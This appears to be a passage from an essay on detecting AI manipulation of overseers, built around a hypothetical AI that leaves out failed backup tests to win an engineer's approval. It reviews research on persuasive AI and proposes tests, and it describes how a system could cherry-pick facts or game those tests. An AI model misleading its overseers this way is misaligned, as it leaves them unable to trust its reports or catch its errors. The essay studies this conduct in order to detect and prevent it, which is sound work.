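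On Joel Rudinow's 1978 account, a manipulator either deceives someone or plays on a supposed weakness, and the influence need not be hidden. It is hard to say whether her mistake counts as a weakness. Everyone has some false beliefs, and trusting a backup that has never caused trouble is hardly a character flaw. But if the AI noticed her mistake and relied on it, it treated the mistake as a weakness, however ordinary it was.

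Other philosophers regard manipulation as a form of trickery. In 1996, Robert Noggle argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. For example, a belief should be true, and a person should focus on what matters most to the decision. The AI didn't give the engineer her false belief about the backup, but it raised her confidence in the whole plan to 95% when it knew that the right figure was 60%. It also kept her attention on the database when the backup had become the more important question. So the AI tricked her by Noggle's standard, even though it never made a false statement.

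This verdict depends on what the AI believed. Suppose it had misread the restore tests and sincerely thought the backup had a 95% chance of working. It would have sent the same message, and the engineer would have approved the same bad plan. On Noggle's 1996 account, this would be an honest mistake, because what matters is whether the influencer regards the resulting belief as faulty. Other supporters of the trickery account ask whether the belief is in fact faulty. An overseer has good reason to care about honest mistakes as well as trickery, since either can lose a hospital's records, but they need different remedies. Better testing could fix the AI's error about the backup, but it wouldn't make the AI disclose the results.

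*Interpersonal Manipulation* argues against the trickery account, while accepting that it covers many standard cases and avoids counterexamples that damaged the alternatives. Pressure is a familiar problem for the account, because someone who nags or threatens to sulk may not be tricking anybody. Noggle's more recent theory (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. When people give in to pressure, their mistake is to act against their own better judgment.

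The engineer makes a mistake by approving a plan she would have refused if she had known what the AI knew. It is still a mistake if the move succeeds. The plan has a 60% chance of being acceptable, so most approvals like this would turn out well, and her organisation might take those results as evidence that the AI had advised her properly.

Most of these accounts give weight to the manipulator's intentions, which makes them hard to apply to an AI. A system trained on overseers' approvals might leave out the backup simply because messages that left out bad news had earned more approvals. This could happen without anyone planning it, and it isn't clear that the system would have intentions in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes several responses, such as dropping the requirement of intent or blaming designers who didn't take enough care to prevent the behaviour.

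Michael Klenk's 2022 account may suit such systems best. He argues that manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons for what they want those people to do. A system selected only for winning approval seems to fit this description even if it has no wish to mislead anyone. Under the same account, an honest system is not manipulative if it answers the engineer's objection in the same words because it has checked the backup and found nothing that should worry her.

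Researchers may not need to settle which account is correct. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher discussed in the entry, suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify what seems objectionable about an influence. In the engineer's case, the objectionable feature seems to be that the AI would say the same thing whether the backup had a 95% or a 60% chance of working. Researchers could test for this by changing the state of the backup and seeing whether the AI's message changes.

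## Tests that could separate informing from manipulating

Changing the state of the backup would show whether the AI's message depends on the facts, but not whether the engineer makes better decisions after reading it. Researchers also disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most published evaluations look for tactics in the AI's messages, which are easier to observe.

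### Judging how an AI persuades

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging the process of persuasion as well as its outcome. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm is damage to the person's ability to decide for themselves, and it can happen even if the decision turns out well.

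Outcomes are hard to predict. An AI that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. It is easier to judge the AI's process in advance, such as whether it relies on fear or lies. Judging the process would also catch a reckless database move that happened to succeed.

El-Sayed and colleagues ranked six mechanisms of persuasion by their risk of process harm. Deception and strategies such as threats or fearmongering rank highest. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting a sound argument to someone doesn't weaken their judgment. For example, an AI might tell a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster than the car. Cherry-picking, which includes leaving out relevant information, falls under a mechanism ranked in the middle.

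The AI that didn't mention the backup personalised its message and cherry-picked its facts. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation can make harmful techniques more effective, but a ranking of separate mechanisms can't show how much worse they are in combination. The engineer approved the move because the AI had answered her objection so well.

Some of the same researchers later helped run an evaluation at Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they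 told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on a policy or got them to agree to sign a petition. In the finance and health conversations, the more manipulative version did better on at least one measure. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to measure an AI's influence.

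It may also be a poor way to detect manipulation. The eight tactics don't include cherry-picking, although the model was arguing for one side in every conversation. A model that hid its goal and calmly presented only the favourable facts could get a perfect score. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a central feature of manipulation is the pursuit of an undisclosed goal that the user has no reason to suspect. By that standard, both versions of Gemini were probably manipulating people, including in the 91% of replies where the second version used none of the eight tactics.

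*CogManip* (2026) tests for 15 manipulation strategies, some of them by comparing a model's written reasoning with its reply. One example is fabrication, where the reasoning contains no solid evidence but the reply gives specific false data. This comparison could help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, which is often impossible from the replies alone. But if a system had merely learned from approvals to leave out bad news, its reasoning might never mention the omission.

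### Six tests

An AI that politely misleads people with true statements could pass all of these evaluations. Researchers would be more likely to catch it if they also examined what its help does for the listener and what it chooses to tell the listener. Six tests could do this. Three have a basis in published research on manipulation, decision aids or learning, and the other three are inferences from experiments that had other purposes.

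1. Reversal: does the method work as well for a false conclusion? (Inferred)
2. Accuracy: do listeners judge better when the right answer varies? (Literature)
3. Disclosure: does the effect survive telling the listener the AI's aim and method? (Literature)
4. Omission: does the effect survive once the listener hears the strongest considerations that the AI left out? (Inferred)
5. Transfer: can the listener answer new questions without the AI? (Literature)
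6. Two-way search: does the AI also raise disagreements that count against its own recommendation? (Inferred)

The table applies them to debunking and bunking. A blank cell means that the experiments covered here provide no data.

| Test | Debunking | Bunking |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Belief fell by 12 points, or 11 with the truth constraint | Belief rose by 14 points, or 5 with the truth constraint |
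| Accuracy | Up 21 points on discussed headlines, but the AI was always right | |
| Disclosure | Belief fell by 9 points when people knew the aim, compared with 11 normally | |
| Omission | Effect survived a second AI's corrections (partial test) | Effect did not survive a second AI's corrections (partial test) |
| Transfer | No improvement on new headlines | |
| Two-way search | | |

### Reversal and accuracy

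In a reversal test, the AI argues for true conclusions in some conversations and false ones in others, with equal effort. A large effect for true conclusions and little or none for false ones would be evidence that the AI is informing people. The results in the table come from the bunking experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). AI dialogue clearly failed the test when the AI could lie, and did better with the truth constraint.

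An AI could pass this test by arguing badly for the false side. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories, belief rose by 16 to 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21% of its conversations, so its result doesn't show that listeners could resist a model that tried to mislead them. A system trained to win approval might also argue weakly for false conclusions in a test but much better for its own plans. Testers therefore have to check how hard the AI tried, as this study did.

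An accuracy test avoids some of this difficulty because it scores the listener's decisions. If the AI informs people, they should accept its advice much more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and their overall accuracy should rise.

Conspiracy theories are badly suited to this test because so few are true that someone who was suspicious of all of them would seem to have good judgment. When Costello and colleagues had an AI with web access check the theories in the bunking experiments, it classified 91% as false and 2% as true.

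Rani and colleagues chose better headlines, since half were real and half were fabricated. If they had kept the six items that their chatbot got wrong, the results would have shown what people did when a persuasive chatbot misled them, although six is a small number.

The main weakness of accuracy tests is that someone has to know the right answers. An AI could be honest about questions that people can check and still mislead them about its own conduct, which they usually can't check.

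### Disclosure and omission

If influence depends on hiding the AI's aim, it should weaken when people learn the aim. An effect that persists after disclosure therefore counts in favour of informing. When Costello and colleagues disclosed the aim in *Just the Facts*, most of the debunking effect remained. The experiment by Boissin and colleagues is less relevant because it varied who seemed to be speaking, but not what people knew about the speaker's aim.

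If a message still persuades people after the speaker admits to being an advocate, that is only weak evidence that it informs rather than manipulates. The false claim that investigators found explosives in the rubble of the World Trade Center may alarm a listener just as much after such an admission. An honest adviser could also fail the test if the disclosure made people distrust sound evidence.

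A stricter version would also disclose the method, for example by telling the engineer that the AI had answered only her stated objection. People in the disclosure experiment were told only about the aim, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a warning about the method.

An omission test gives the listener the missing information instead of just warning about it. Researchers measure the listener's belief after the AI's message, have a well-informed person add the strongest considerations the AI left out, and measure the belief again. In the invented example, hearing about the backup would reverse the engineer's decision, so the AI would fail. If the missing facts wouldn't have changed her decision, leaving them out would be a reasonable way to save her time.

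The closest evidence is that corrections after the bunking experiments reversed the effect of bunking, and in the fourth experiment they also preserved the effect of debunking. This difference is the best evidence in the table that debunking gave people reasons that stand up to scrutiny.

But the second AI's job was to rebut false claims, and an AI that misleads with true statements makes few of them. Among specific, checkable claims about the theory, 5.9% were false in the truth-constrained bunking conversations, compared with 4.0% in the debunking ones. A test for omissions needs someone who knows what the AI left out. If only the AI has read years of server logs, it could pass because nobody else would know what was missing.

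### Transfer and two-way search

In a transfer test, people answer new questions without the AI, so they can't do well just by deferring to it. The explanations that Buçinca and colleagues aimed at people's likely mistakes passed this test. In another group, each person chose an exercise first, and the AI then explained how its own choice differed. That group got 43% of the later questions right, which was not significantly better than the 39% for ordinary explanations. Responding to someone's actual choice didn't clearly help, even though it is closer to what a belief-targeted dialogue does.

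Debunking hasn't passed this test, since Rani and colleagues found no improvement in people's unaided judgment. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to do better alone at the start of sessions if their chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46), and worse if it gave the answer immediately (−0.31). But the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

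A change in other beliefs does not by itself show transfer, because misleading someone can also cause it. In the first bunking experiment, arguing for one conspiracy theory raised belief in others. The spillover to other conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues found in 2024 is therefore not enough to show better judgment.

Failing a transfer test doesn't show that an AI is manipulative. It might prove to the engineer that the old database will stay online on Saturday, which is useful to know but may not help her judge the next move. A manipulative AI can also pass the test by teaching people real skills while avoiding the subject it needs them to overlook. The engineer could become an expert on keeping databases online and never ask about backups.

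Two-way search, an idea that comes from double crux, tests what the AI volunteers. Before the conversation, researchers list the points on which the AI and the listener disagree, and mark those that would make the listener less likely to accept the recommendation. An informative AI should raise the important points among those marked.

Buçinca and colleagues built a limited form of this into their system. Its explanations could include ways a layperson's likely choice of exercise was better than the AI's. But they designed the AI to be wrong on some tasks. In those cases it compared one wrong exercise with another, so even a fair comparison couldn't reveal the right answer.

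An AI could easily cheat on such a test by comparing its plan with a worse one, or by admitting several small faults to seem balanced. The test should therefore give credit for the points an AI raises against itself only if they would change the decision, alone or together, regardless of how many it raises.

Accuracy and omission are probably the most useful tests for oversight, because they measure whether the listener would make the same decision with better information. But a system that passes them on one subject, such as news headlines, may still mislead people on another, such as an engineer asking about a database. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini's influence was greatest in finance and smallest in health, and that results from people in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US.

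### When the overseer can't check the claims

The engineer can't run an accuracy test or an omission test on Saturday's move, because she doesn't know the right answer or what is missing. Her organisation could test the system on old moves with known outcomes and show her the results, but the system might be less candid about new plans that need approval. She therefore needs some protection at the time of the decision.

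The easiest test to run is to require the AI to list counter-considerations. It might have to give the three strongest reasons against the move and its estimate of the chance that the plan is acceptable. An honest answer would put the failed restore tests near the top and give an estimate of 60%, so the engineer would no longer have to think of the backup herself.

A dishonest system could still leave the backup off the list or claim that the tests had gone well. But that would be a false answer to a direct question, which a reviewer could later discover. Without the requirement, its silence might not break any rule. Reading the list would take up some of her ten minutes, and the warnings would lead her to refuse some sound plans. The list also needs a length limit, because an AI could hide one serious problem among 30 trivial ones.

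A second AI could look for problems that the first left out. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using AI debaters and critics because people who rate an AI's messages may not notice manipulation, and may even rate it favourably. The bunking corrections and the debate experiments give this idea some support. The corrections also show that a critic can be useful even if it is another instance of the same model, but they dealt with false claims about well-known theories, not omissions from a plan. A critic of the database plan would give the engineer twice as much to read. If it raised weak objections to every plan, she might refuse good plans or learn to ignore it.

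Software that labels manipulation would take her less time. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing the manipulative tactics of language models. Such a tool could warn her about false urgency or an appeal to guilt, but it would find much less to flag in a single true sentence about whether the database will stay online.

An outside reviewer can skip the AI's arguments and try to restore the backups from ten approved plans picked at random. If the engineer is right that backups work 95% of the time, the chance that three or more will fail is only about 1%. If backups work only 60% of the time, that chance is about 83%. So ten restore tests would probably reveal that the system's messages were leaving her far too confident, even if every sentence in them was true.

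The reviewer needs time, skill and access to sensitive hospital systems. Reviewing plans before the moves would delay the moves, but a review afterwards would be too late to save any records already lost. The reviewer also has to think of testing the backups. If the AI must list the reasons against its plan, the reviewer can start with those, then check some risks the AI left out. A second AI with access to the logs could suggest what else to check, and the extra work is easiest to justify for moves that nobody can undo.
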